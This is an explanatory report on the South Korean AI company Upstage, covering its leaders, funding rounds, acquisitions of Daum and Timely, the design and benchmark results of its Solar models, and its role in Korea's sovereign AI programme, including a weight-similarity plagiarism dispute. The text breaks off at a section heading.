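# Upstage: its leaders, its Solar language models and its part in South Korea's sovereign AI programme

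## What is Upstage, who runs it and who pays for it?

Upstage is a South Korean artificial intelligence company that makes document-processing software and a family of language models called Solar. Kim Sung-hoon (Sung Kim), its chief executive, founded it in October 2020 with Lee Hwal-seok and Park Eun-jung (Lucy Park). The company sells mainly to businesses and public bodies, although in 2026 it also bought Daum, once the country's dominant web portal. Upstage leads a consortium in the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, a competition in which the science ministry gives selected teams computing power and data and eliminates some at each evaluation.

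A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so can write, summarise and answer questions. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, on which developers build many applications. A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters, whether or not its data and code are public. Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build, run and keep using without another country's permission. People disagree about how much of it must be made domestically, which matters for Upstage because it trains its models with American chips and cloud services and has American shareholders.

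### Founders and managers

According to the Milken Institute's short biography, *Sung Kim*, Kim co-founded Nara Vision in 1995 and, as its chief technology officer, worked on KkebiMail, one of Korea's first webmail services. At Daegu University, where he took his first degree in 1996, he developed Kkachine, which the biography calls Korea's first automated search engine. For his doctorate at the University of California, Santa Cruz (2006), he used machine learning to predict software bugs. After a postdoctoral position at MIT, he became a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in 2009, a post from which he is still on leave. From 2017 to 2020 he was the founding head of Clova AI at Naver, the Korean search company. Many Korean students know him from his online course, "Deep Learning for Everyone".

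Kim is also Upstage's largest shareholder (Jun, 2026, *Upstage faces IPO uncertainty amid ex-presidential secretary's shareholding controversy*). Jin Yoon-jung, the finance chief, appeared with Kim at a press event on 16 June 2026. The heads of two newly bought businesses joined them. Lee Geon-su runs AXZ, which operates Daum, and Kim Dae-hwan runs Timely, an agent service. Edaily's *[일문일답]업스테이지, ‘다음’ 인수로 ‘AI 토크노믹스’ 시동…수익성 우려 돌파* (2026) identifies all four. Upstage had about 180 staff at the time, according to *[종합] AI 모델부터 포털까지…업스테이지 컴퍼니, 에이전트 시대 연다* (이, 2026).

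### Products and income

Banks, insurers and ministries keep much of their information in contracts, invoices, forms and financial statements, whose varied layouts ordinary software cannot easily read. Upstage's Document Intelligence finds the key information in these documents and converts the text into structured formats such as HTML, which language models and other programs can use. Amazon (2025), announcing its partnership with Upstage, described this product and the Solar models then on sale: Solar Mini (10.7 billion parameters), Solar Pro (22 billion) and the newer Solar Pro 2 (31 billion). These models are small compared with those of the largest American laboratories, and Upstage markets them on their cost, command of Korean and ability.

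In June 2026 the company added Upstage Studio, which automates office work by dividing it into steps that customers can combine in different orders. A person checks the result after each step. This makes the system less autonomous but gives customers more control, which suits those in regulated industries. According to KoreaTechDesk, Upstage's clients include Samsung and Korean insurers, and the company reports growing use by insurers in the United States.

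It is harder to judge how much money all this brings in. *Upstage, Preparing for IPO with Daum and Timely* (Asia Business Daily, 2026) reports that Kim told the June press event that more than 200 companies in Korea, the United States, Japan and elsewhere were adopting Upstage's AI, and that new contracts signed in the first half of 2026 had already exceeded the total for 2025. Signed contracts do not show how much revenue Upstage has received or whether it makes a profit. The customer count does not establish growth, since Amazon's announcement ten months earlier had already mentioned hundreds of organisations using Solar. Edaily's headline on the June event referred to worries about profitability.

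Kim answered those worries with what the company calls "AI tokenomics", the idea that Upstage earns more as people consume more tokens through its models. In his example, if 10 million daily visitors to Daum each made ten searches, Solar would process 100 million queries a day. That figure measures demand for computing, not income. Visitors do not pay Daum for each search, and a payment from Daum's operator to Upstage would only move money within one group. Income from outside would have to come from advertisers, partners or subscribers. According to 이, a questioner at the event also asked whether the makers of chips and other infrastructure take most of the profit in AI. Kim replied that added value grows towards the upper layers of the industry, which include models and applications.

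### Funding

Upstage has paid for its growth with investors' money, and the sums rose steeply in 2026.

| Date | Round | Amount | Investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Series A | 31.6 billion won | SoftBank Ventures Asia, Korea Development Bank, KT and Mirae Asset Venture Investment, across this round and the next | – |
| April 2024 | Series B | 100 billion won | See above | – |
| August 2025 | Series B extension | 45 million dollars | Korea Development Bank, Amazon, AMD | – |
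| Spring 2026 | Series C | 560 billion won approved, probably including about 180 billion raised in April | National Growth Fund, Korea Development Bank, SK Networks, Sage Partners, Woori Venture Partners, Mirae Asset and others | About 1.3 trillion won before the new money |
| November 2026 | Series C, second part | Under way | Nvidia (planned) | About 2 trillion won, by press reports |

On 30 April 2026 a committee of the Korea National Growth Fund, which the government set up to finance strategic industries, approved an investment of 560 billion won (about 380 million dollars) in Upstage. According to the financial regulator's breakdown, reported in Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Invests 560 Billion Won in 'Sovereign AI' Firm Upstage*, the fund supplied 100 billion won, the state-owned Korea Development Bank 30 billion and private investors the other 430 billion, so a little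 under a quarter was public money. The Korea Times' *Gov't to inject $380.6 mil. into Korean AI startup Upstage* (2026), however, presented all of it as government money, and Jun credited the whole sum to the fund. Digital Today named the main private investors and reported Upstage's valuation as 1.3 trillion won.

The Korean press also reports a Series C round of about 180 billion won in April (장, 2026, *[유미's 픽] 앤트로픽에 돈 몰리는데…IPO 앞둔 업스테이지, 자금 확보 '고심'*). This is probably part of the 560 billion rather than extra money. In June, Upstage said it had raised about 730 billion won in total. The rounds before 2026 come to roughly 200 billion, so adding 560 billion gives about 760 billion, which is close to Upstage's figure. Adding another 180 billion would bring the total to about 940 billion.

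According to 장, Upstage was seeking another 200 billion won in September, ahead of its stock market listing, and observers by then valued the company at around 2 trillion won. The rise is smaller than it seems, because a company worth 1.3 trillion won that raises 560 billion in new capital is worth almost 1.9 trillion once the money arrives, even if its prospects haven't improved.

On 9 November Upstage announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would invest in the second part of the Series C, according to Edaily's *업스테이지, 엔비디아 투자 받는다…‘솔라’ 글로벌 공략 확대* (2026). This may be the same fundraising as September's under a different name. Nvidia was more cautious about timing. It announced an investment in one Korean start-up, Point2, and listed Upstage among three others in which it plans to invest, according to Yicai's *英伟达宣布对多家韩国AI初创企业投资计划* (2026).

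More than half of the 560 billion won is to go on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) and other resources for training models. This spending recurs with every new model, which is one reason Upstage wants access to the stock market.

### The planned listing

Upstage chose KB Securities and Mirae Asset Securities in December 2025 to manage a share sale. The Mirae Asset group is therefore both an investor in the company and one of its underwriters. In May 2026 Digital Today reported that Upstage was aiming to list on the KOSPI, Korea's main exchange, in the second half of the year, at a valuation of up to 5 trillion won. By late November, according to 장, the company was considering the KOSDAQ first, the market where many Korean technology firms list, because the Korea Exchange had encouraged it to do so and the outcome of a KOSPI review was uncertain. Upstage says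 it has not decided on the market or the date. In June, investment bankers told Jun that a dispute over shares once held by Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI, could lower Upstage's valuation and count against it in the review.

The wider market may matter as much. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, raised 81.3 billion dollars when it listed on 19 November, roughly 600 times what Upstage was seeking in its pre-listing round. Korean venture funds are small by comparison, and people in the industry told 장 that investment may now concentrate in a few global leaders. Others expect Anthropic's success to draw money into AI generally. If it doesn't, Upstage will need more state help to cover its training costs.

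### Daum, Timely and Cohere

Upstage paid for Daum with shares instead of cash. It signed a preliminary agreement in January 2026 with Kakao, the internet company that owned Daum's operator, AXZ, and the final contract followed on 7 May after about four months of checks. Kakao agreed to hand over its entire holding in AXZ in return for some Upstage shares, Digital Today reported. The companies did not disclose financial terms in January, but investment bankers put the deal at about 200 billion won, according to *Upstage Signs MOU to Acquire Daum Operator AXZ in Share Swap* on the news aggregator Particle.news. If that estimate is right and Upstage issued new shares at its spring valuation, Kakao would hold about a tenth of the company. Kakao also put money into a 16.2 billion won capital increase at AXZ to keep it running during the sale, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Participates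 in 16.2 Billion Won AXZ Capital Increase*.

Upstage had two uses for Daum, the first as a source of training data. Daum's blogs and discussion forums hold decades of everyday Korean writing, and The Investor described the plan to train on them as the centre of the deal. Korean text on that scale is scarce, and a rival cannot simply buy the same archive. Private users wrote the posts, and the January plan was to remove identifying details before training on them.

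The second was an audience. Daum's operator planned to introduce AI Overview in July 2026 and extend it to all queries by the end of the year. The feature places a summary with its sources above the search results. Lee Geon-su admitted at the press event that such summaries would hardly set Daum apart from Naver or Google. He is counting on specialised searches for shopping, restaurants and property, where Solar would work from partners' databases, but he had no confirmed partners in June.

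Timely, which Upstage bought on 9 June, offers about 70 models from 12 companies in one service, where an organisation's staff can build AI agents and share them with colleagues. More than 600 institutions use it, including local governments and schools. Timely fits the token plan imperfectly, because Solar doesn't produce the tokens when a customer picks another developer's model.

In November Upstage formed a partnership with Cohere, a Canadian company that also sells AI to businesses. They agreed to combine Solar Pro, Solar Mini and Upstage's Document Parse with North, Cohere's platform for workplace agents. The Korea Herald's *Upstage teams up with Canada's Cohere for sovereign AI solutions* (2026) reported that customers will be able to install the package on their own machines or run it in a private section of a cloud. Sovereignty here means a customer's control over its own data, which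 a Canadian supplier can offer a Korean bank as well as a Korean supplier can. 장 sees the partnership partly as a way for Upstage to meet global investors.

### American chips and Korean sovereignty

Amazon and AMD are suppliers to Upstage as well as shareholders. Under the 2025 agreement, Amazon's cloud division became Upstage's preferred provider for building, training and deploying future foundation models, on infrastructure that includes Amazon's own chips. In March 2026 Upstage agreed to deploy AMD's MI355 processors for both Solar and its model in the state project (Lee, 2026, *Upstage deepens partnership with AMD to power sovereign AI push*). Nvidia, another American company, has announced that the project will use its NeMo software and open Nemotron datasets.

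Kim's own case for sovereign AI makes this awkward. In June, days after the US government placed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models, he argued that a country that owns a technology can cut off the supply whenever its interests require it. The same reasoning applies to processors and cloud services. A halt in supplies could prevent Upstage from training its next model, even though an American minority shareholder cannot easily take away one it has already trained.

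Upstage came closest to giving an answer when it made the AMD deal. Kim said that AMD's chips would be instrumental in building Korea's sovereign model, and that pairing them with domestic infrastructure would make the country competitive. Upstage and AMD also presented the agreement as a way to diversify the hardware. Buying from several American companies protects Upstage if one of them fails or raises its prices, but offers little protection against US government decisions that affect them all.

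Since July 2026, Daum's AI Overview has run Solar on RNGD processors from FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer. 정 (2026) called this the country's first commercial "full-stack sovereign AI" in *다음 AI 요약, 퓨리오사AI NPU로 돌린다”…'풀스택 소버린 AI' 첫 상용화*. The phrase fits the daily operation of that one service, but Upstage still depends on American suppliers for training, which takes far more computing power.

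## How are the Solar models built, and how good are they?

Upstage made SOLAR 10.7B, released in December 2023, by enlarging a model that another company had trained. It trained Solar Open 1 (January 2026) from scratch, and six months later reused a small part of that model in Solar Open 2. Upstage has published technical reports on all three, so it is easier to see how they were built than it is for most commercial models.

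### SOLAR 10.7B and depth up-scaling

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer refines the numbers that represent the text. Deeper stacks tend to be more capable but cost more to train. *SOLAR 10.7B* (2023) introduced a cheaper way to get one, called depth up-scaling. Upstage started with a 32-layer model whose weights came from Mistral 7B, made by the French company Mistral, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Solar*. It then took four steps:

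1. Copy the model, which gives two identical stacks of 32 layers.
2. Remove the last 8 layers from the first copy and the first 8 from the second, which leaves 24 in each.
3. Place the second stack after the first to form a single model of 48 layers.
4. Train this model further on ordinary text.

If the original has n layers and each copy loses m, the result has s = 2(n − m) layers, here 2(32 − 8) = 48. Only layers 9 to 24 of the original now appear twice. At the join, layer 24 feeds into layer 9. Joining the full copies would create a larger mismatch, because layer 32, which prepares the final prediction, would feed into layer 1, which takes unprocessed tokens as input. The joined model still performs worse than the original at first, so the fourth step is necessary. *XMainframe* (2024), which describes another team's use of the method, notes this initial drop and a quick recovery. That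 team extended a 30-layer DeepSeek coding model to 48 layers by cutting six from each copy.

Upstage reported that SOLAR 10.7B beat Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on various benchmarks. The larger Solar Pro followed in December 2024, with a claimed 50% improvement over the smaller model on key benchmarks (Amazon's *Upstage releases next generation Solar Pro generative AI LLM on AWS* (2024)). The still larger Solar Pro 2 came out in 2025. That July, it was the only Korean model that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, listed as a frontier model, according to Asia Business Daily's *Registered as a Global Frontier Model by Artificial Analysis... First in Korea*.

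### Solar Open 1

Solar Open 1 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives its size as 102 billion parameters, with 12 billion active for each token. Each of the 48 layers contains 128 sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to the 8 that suit it best. One additional shared expert processes every token. About 12% of the parameters are active for each token, although only about 7% of the experts are, because other parts of the model, such as attention, run for every token. The design saves computation but not memory, since the next token may need different experts and all 102 billion parameters must therefore stay loaded.

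Routers tend to overuse a few experts and underuse the rest. In trials on a 10-billion-parameter prototype, Upstage found that adjusting the router's scores evened out expert use in the later layers but not the early ones, so it added a penalty for uneven use during training.

Much of the model's efficiency in Korean comes from its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Tokenizers designed around English or Chinese break Korean into many small pieces. Upstage trained its own on data that was 22% Korean and gave it a large vocabulary of 196,608 tokens. In Korean answers without a written chain of reasoning, each token covers 4.69 bytes on average, against 3.45 for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 3.19 for DeepSeek V3. A Korean syllable takes three bytes, so a passage of 1,000 syllables needs about 640 tokens with Upstage's tokenizer and 870 with OpenAI's. A model performs a round of computation for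 every token it writes, and suppliers charge by the token, so at the same price per token the passage would cost about a quarter less with Upstage's tokenizer. The advantage over other Korean developers is much smaller. The tokenizer of KORMo, another Korean model, averages 4.47 bytes per token.

Upstage trained Solar Open 1 on 19.7 trillion tokens. General English text made up 13 trillion, mathematics and code 3.7 trillion, and general Korean text 1.1 trillion. The rest was Japanese, other languages and specialised material on finance, law and medicine. Korean accounts for 0.8% of the indexed web, so Upstage used Solar Pro 2 and other developers' open models to generate 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, almost a quarter of the training data. One passage of the report describes all of this synthetic text as Korean. That seems inconsistent with the 1.1 trillion tokens of general Korean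 text, and much of the synthetic text was probably English, mathematics or code.

The synthetic share of the training data rose from 10% in the first phase to 64% in a later one, while Upstage tightened its filters until only the top 35% of documents by educational quality remained. The model matched GLM-4.5-Base, a Chinese model of similar size, on English tests after training on about 11 trillion tokens and on Korean tests after 17.8 trillion. GLM's developers had used 23 trillion. Upstage calls this comparison preliminary, and it covers only three benchmarks in each language.

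The available hardware determined the size of the model. Upstage had 480 Nvidia B200 processors in 60 servers and about three months for the main training run. Its engineers raised the training speed from 4,000 to 7,200 tokens a second. If those figures are per processor, as the schedule implies, this cut the run from about 119 days to 66. Lablup, which operates the computing clusters, told ZDNet Korea in October 2026 that the number of servers for developing Solar had since doubled to 120.

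After learning from text, the model went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its better answers more likely. Systems that generate answers, score them and train on them at the same time are hard to change because adjusting one part disturbs the others. Upstage's SnapPO (Snapshot Sampling for Policy Optimization) does these three steps separately. First, the current model writes several answers to each question, typically 8 to 16, and the system saves them with the probabilities the model gave them. A second process scores the saved answers, for example by checking a mathematical result or running a program. Training then uses the saved answers and scores, and the updated model starts the next round.

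This lets engineers change a scoring rule without generating the answers again, or mix mathematics, coding and safety exercises in new proportions. However, the answers come from a slightly older version of the model than the one being trained, which the saved probabilities help to correct for. Upstage says SnapPO scales almost linearly with added machines, but the report includes no test of whether it produces a better model than a conventional system would.

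The finished model was strongest on Korean professional knowledge. In Upstage's tests it scored 84.4 on Korean medical licensing questions, against 80.5 for GLM-4.5-Air and 75.8 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at its high reasoning setting. The OpenAI model scored ten points higher than Upstage's on Korean versions of a mathematics competition and almost ten points higher (78.0 against 68.1) on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions in English.

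### Solar Open 2

Upstage enlarged Solar Open 1 by widening its layers, although it had expected to use depth up-scaling to reach about 200 billion parameters. Solar Open 2, released on 22 July 2026, still has 48 layers, but each has 320 experts for the router to choose from. Each token still goes to eight of these and one shared expert. Total parameters therefore rose from 102 billion to 250 billion, while active parameters rose only from 12 billion to 15 billion, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

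Upstage also changed the attention layers, which let each token draw on earlier ones. In standard softmax attention, the model compares each token with every token before it and keeps a record of them all. A text eight times as long needs a record eight times as large and about 64 times as many comparisons. Linear attention instead updates a fixed-size summary with each token, which takes much less computation and memory for long texts but can lose detail. Solar Open 2 has 12 groups of layers, each with one softmax layer followed by three linear ones. The 12 softmax layers can still retrieve an exact passage from far back, while the 36 linear layers reduce the computation and memory needed.

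This made it practical to extend the context window, the most text the model can handle at once, from 131,072 tokens to 1,048,576. With 16-bit numbers and the model's published dimensions, the record of a text that long occupies about 52 gigabytes with softmax attention in 12 of the 48 layers, compared with about 206 if all 48 used it. Lee Hwal-seok, the co-founder who is now chief technology officer, described the same reduction to roughly a quarter at the launch (안, 2026, *업스테이지, 독파모 2차 '솔라 오픈2' 공개…"GPU 2장으로 실무형 AI 구현"*).

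The linear layers also have an unusual way of revising their summary. Each token supplies a key k, which marks where information belongs, and a value v, which is the information itself. Leaving out a gradual decay, the summary S changes as follows:

S(new) = S − βk(kᵀS) + βkvᵀ

The second term erases part of what the layer holds under that key, and the third writes the new value. For a key of length one, the old content is multiplied by 1 − β. Most linear-attention designs keep β between 0 and 1, so old content can only shrink or stay the same. Solar Open 2 allows values up to 2, so the multiplier can be negative and the layer can reverse the sign of old content. A layer needs this ability to track, for instance, whether a symbol has appeared an odd or even number of times. In trials on a 10-billion-parameter model, the change reduced the training tokens needed by only about 1%. Linear attention,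 combined with the removal of explicit position markers, reduced them by about 17%.

No published result measures how well the model uses its full million-token context window. It scored 62.3 on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, up from 36.0 for Solar Open 1. But Solar Open 1 was tested on the same documents with a window one-eighth the size, so they can fill only a small part of the new model's window.

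Upstage copied 5.69 billion parameters from Solar Open 1, about 2.3% of the new model, and set the rest to random values. It copied the parts whose shape had not changed, including the vocabulary, the shared experts and much of the attention mechanism. To test the benefit, engineers trained two 200-billion-parameter versions that differed only in their starting parameter values. The version with the copied parameters reached a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 1.8 after 12.6 billion tokens, while the other took 21.5 billion.

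That is 41% fewer tokens, but the comparison covered only the very beginning of training. The measured saving of 8.9 billion tokens is less than 0.1% of the about 12 trillion used in the full run. The gap was still widening when the comparison ended, and the advantage may have grown or faded later.

For the main phase of training, Upstage cut a pool of 20 trillion tokens to 10 trillion by removing duplicates and favouring rare, high-quality material. At the launch, Kim attributed the model's better Korean to a large increase in Korean data, though English still made up more than 80% of the mixture. About 60% of the mixture was synthetic.

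Upstage then trained twelve specialist versions of the model, each for a different skill. Three were for mathematics, science and code. Five were agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as search engines and code editors. The other four covered following instructions, human preferences, safety and declining to answer when unsure.

Upstage merged the specialist models by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The final model wrote its own answers, and for each token, the relevant specialist supplied the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token. Training then moved the final model's probabilities towards the specialist's. Training on answers written by the specialists would have been the simplest method, but it would have given the final model no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Because the method Upstage used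 aims to match the specialists, the final model has little chance of surpassing them.

### Upstage's own results

All the scores in this table come from Upstage's own tests. MiMo-V2.5, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are open-weight models slightly larger than Solar Open 2.

| Test | Solar Open 1 | Solar Open 2 | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 15.4 | 70.4 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
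| Terminal Bench Hard (command-line tasks) | 2.3 | 28.3 | 41.7 | 34.1 |
| APEX-Agents (professional tasks) | 2.4 | 16.6 | 13.4 | 13.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 56.5 | 92.4 | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.2 | 86.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Average of nine Korean tests | 67.0 | 85.4 | 77.5 | 84.9 |

Solar Open 2 is much better than Solar Open 1, especially on tasks that take many steps. It can now repair most of the software faults in SWE-Bench Verified, although both Chinese models do slightly better. It is further behind them on command-line work, which Upstage acknowledges as a weakness.

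Upstage reports that Solar Open 2 had the highest average on Korean tests of the six models it compared. But three of the nine tests are Upstage's own: a mathematics test, a banking test and Ko-GDPval, in which models produce finished office documents such as reports and spreadsheets. Without those three, Solar Open 2 still leads, but its average of 83.9 is too close to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 83.6 for the lead to mean much.

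Removing the in-house tests makes a bigger difference to the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Solar Open 2 leads it by 4.6 points across all nine tests, but by 0.9 across the six public ones. Most of the larger lead comes from Ko-GDPval, where Solar Open 2 scored 86.8 and GPT-5.4 mini 59.4. Upstage trained Solar Open 2 on tasks of the same general kind, using OfficeVerse, a system it built to generate and grade them. The company says it kept benchmark material out of the training data. Even so, the test closely resembles the training, and Solar Open 1, which did not have that preparation, scored 3.4.

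GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 were the only closed models in the Korean comparison. Both are small, fast models, much less capable than the best their makers offered in July 2026. The results support Upstage's claim to compete with inexpensive models in Korean, but they don't show that Solar Open 2 is close to the leading closed models.

Upstage also compared Solar Open 2 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 835 turns of Korean conversation, with the models' names hidden. The judges, whom the report does not identify, preferred Solar's answer on 44.1% of the turns and DeepSeek's on 26.6%. This margin is wider than on the public tests and may reflect qualities that multiple-choice questions miss, such as the handling of contested Korean issues.

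Kim also promoted the model on cost, saying at the launch that Solar Open 2 can run on two B200 processors, whereas some recent models need 16. At 16 bits each, its 250 billion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, more than two of these processors can hold. To make the model fit, Nota, a Korean company in Upstage's consortium, compressed it by storing the parameters less precisely and removing some of them. Nota says that this reduces performance only slightly.

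### Outside measurements

In June 2026 Upstage announced that a preview of Solar Open 2 had scored 44.4 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Asia Business Daily described the score as similar to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. Kim said he aimed to have the best open model by the end of the year.

The released version scored 37 in August, second among the four models then in the state project. It was behind Motif 3 (47) and ahead of SK Telecom's A.X-K2 (35) and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 (31), according to 정 (2026), in *'독파모' 글로벌 성능 평가서 모티프·업스테이지 1·2위*. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that the model got worse. 정 points out that the score depends heavily on which tests the index includes, and that an update can drop a whole subject such as mathematics.

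Upstage's other August score, 42, belongs to Solar Pro 4, a separate closed model that it sells through its own service. Artificial Analysis' *Korean AI lab Upstage has released Solar Pro 4* (2026) gives a score of 14 for Solar Pro 3, which dates from April. On a test of command-line work, the score rose from 12% to 57%. The new model also gives far fewer false answers, mainly because it declines more often. It attempted 41% of the factual questions, against 92% for its predecessor, but both got 19% right, so its knowledge hasn't increased. The change is still a real improvement for a bank or an insurer, since a refusal usually does less harm than an invented answer.

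Solar Pro 4 also became the first Korean model on Agent Arena, ranking 44th for performance as an agent (Edaily, *韓 AI 첫 ‘에이전트 아레나’ 입성…업스테이지 44위*, 2026). *Upstage unveils 'Solar Pro 4,' becomes first Korean model listed* (Gwon, 2026) put the model at about the level of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Open Chinese models were by then about 15 points ahead of Solar Open 2. An updated DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released nine days after Solar Open 2, scored 52. It cost $0.28 per million output tokens, compared with $1.20 for Solar Pro 4. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 also scored 52, with only 27 billion parameters, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 53 (Willison, 2026).

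Artificial Analysis has made the index harder since August. In September it added more realistic office tasks and dropped GPQA-Diamond because the best models were already scoring close to the maximum (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Solar Pro 4's score fell from 42 to 27 on what appears to be an intermediate version (Artificial Analysis' *Solar Pro 4*), then to 14 on what appears to be the current one. In *Solar Open2 250B*, the software supplier Opper lists Solar Open 2 at 24.7, which would fit the intermediate version. Artificial Analysis' own listing for Solar Open 2 shows no overall score.

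Solar Pro 4's score of 14 is below the median of 21 for models in its price range, according to Artificial Analysis. On the intermediate version of the index, it scored 27, well above the median of 13. The group of models used to calculate the median has probably changed as well. When the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) collected the scores for *AA Intelligence Index* on 2 November, only 15 of the 87 models he had matched to the site had a total on version 5.0. If those are mostly recent models, Solar Pro 4 is now being compared with stronger ones.

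Other models' scores from November show more clearly where it stands. Mistral Large 4, a European open-weight model, scored 26, and Inkling 2 Mini, a small open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 20. Meta's inexpensive Muse Ember scored 36, level with one of Anthropic's Claude Haiku models, apparently on the same version of the index (Artificial Analysis (2026)). The strongest closed models rank higher still. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

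Solar Pro 4 also generates a lot of text, producing 243 million tokens in the current tests, two and a half times the median. An efficient tokenizer saves customers little money when outputs are this long.

The index is a poor guide to how well Solar handles Korean, because its tests are mainly in English. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a separate multilingual index that includes Korean, but that index uses only about 400 multiple-choice questions per language. A Korean insurer choosing a model to read claims would learn more by testing Solar and its rivals on the insurer's own documents.

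## How has Upstage fared in South Korea's sovereign AI programme?

Upstage has survived both rounds of elimination in the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project and is one of three teams still competing. In August 2026 it came second, 0.7 points behind SK Telecom, without leading in any category. The science ministry plans to choose two finalists in early 2027.

### Aim, support and scoring

The project aims to produce Korean models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams from 15 applicants by reading their proposals and then hearing presentations from ten of them, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*. Each team is a consortium led by one company, and Upstage leads one of the five. Two public bodies, the National IT Industry Promotion Agency and the Telecommunications Technology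 Association, oversee the programme (The Investor).

For the third round, the state is renting 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors for each remaining team, at a cost of about 40 billion won per team, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026). That is about 7% of what Upstage raised in spring 2026, but it covers only one round. Upstage was also the only one of the original five teams to win support for recruiting from abroad, and it planned to hire three specialists in model design and training.

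Each evaluation is scored out of 100, with up to 40 points from benchmarks, 35 from ten outside experts and 25 from users. The experts read each team's technical report and training logs. In the first round, the users were 49 professionals, including heads of AI start-ups, who tried websites built on the models and judged their usefulness and running costs.

A model must also count as independent. The ministry's notice, which Digital Today quoted, defines an independent model as a domestic one whose developers do everything from design to pre-training, as opposed to a foreign model that has been fine-tuned, or trained a little further. Teams may use open-source components, but they must set the weights to initial values and train the model themselves. They must also respect licences, disclose what they drew on, and be able to keep developing and running the model without outside control.

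### The consortium

Upstage develops the model, and its partners do most of the supporting work. Flitto, a translation company, collects data. Nota compresses the models, and Lablup manages the computing clusters. KAIST and Sogang University contribute research (Asia Economy's *Upstage Aims for 'AI Technology Leadership' with New 300B-Parameter Solar Model*). Other start-ups, including Law&Company, VUNO and MakinaRocks, apply the models in law, medicine and defence respectively. Upstage's team was the only one of the original five without a large corporation.

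Lablup's job has grown with the project. A large training run divides its calculations among many servers, so one failure can stop all of them. When Upstage doubled its training servers to 120 for the third round, the number of spares rose from three to seven, Lablup's research head Hwang Eun-jin told ZDNet Korea. The spares generate data or test models until a training server breaks down. When one does, a software agent that Upstage built moves the work to a spare and restarts the run, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.

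### The dispute over GLM-4.5-Air

The five teams presented their first models in Seoul on 30 December 2025. Kim gave the only live demonstration, of Solar Open 1, according to Asia Economy's *Upstage*. He also announced plans for versions with 200 billion and later 300 billion parameters.

Two days later Ko Seok-hyun, head of the Korean start-up Sionic AI, alleged that Solar Open 1 was a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. If so, Upstage had broken the project's central rule with public money. Ko had compared the two models' weights and found that some of their LayerNorm parameters, which keep the numbers passing through a model within a stable range, were 96.8% similar (Asia Economy's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*).

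Kim replied on 2 January at Upstage's office, in front of about 70 people from industry and government and some 2,000 online viewers. Digital Today reported that he showed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. According to KoreaTechDesk, the records showed that the model's prediction error started high and fell gradually, while its scores on a general knowledge test rose. A model trained from random values follows this pattern, whereas a fine-tuned copy would have started with a low error because the original had already learned to predict text.

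Kim also said that Ko had used the wrong statistic, and he was right. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same. Developers normally set every LayerNorm weight to 1 before training, which then moves each one up or down. Two unrelated models can therefore have very similar lists simply because both consist of numbers around 1. For long lists with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, whose variations are unrelated, the cosine similarity is approximately

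μ² / (μ² + σ²)

A mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 give 1/1.04, or about 0.96. A standard deviation of 0.18 gives almost exactly Ko's figure.

Pearson correlation removes this effect by subtracting each list's mean before comparing the lists. Unrelated lists then score near 0, while a lightly fine-tuned copy should still score near 1. Upstage repeated the comparison using Pearson correlation and found that the patterns did not match, according to Asia Economy's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. Both models have open weights, so anyone can check this result. Lim Sung-bin, a statistics professor at Korea University, agreed that cosine similarity alone cannot establish plagiarism.

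Kim also argued, less convincingly, that because LayerNorm parameters make up about 0.0004% of Solar Open 1, the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. That share shows how little of the model Ko's figure covered (roughly 400,000 of 102 billion parameters), but it is no evidence about the rest. Kim's comparison of the tokenizers was more useful. Solar's vocabulary has about 196,000 entries and the other model's about 150,000, and they share only 80,000. Kim said that related tokenizers usually have more than 70% in common, compared with 41% here.

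Ko's report soon went offline. In a later post he argued instead that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code without crediting it. Kim replied that major developers do not publish their training code, so Upstage could not have copied it. But he acknowledged that the software that runs Upstage's finished model had used open-source code from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The licence allowed this, and Upstage corrected its attribution.

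On 3 January Ko apologised to Kim and others for making his allegations so suddenly, saying that he had gone public before checking further. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, thanked both men. Yoo (2026) wrote in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the affair had started a wider debate about whether the state should keep paying for home-grown models.

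### The first results

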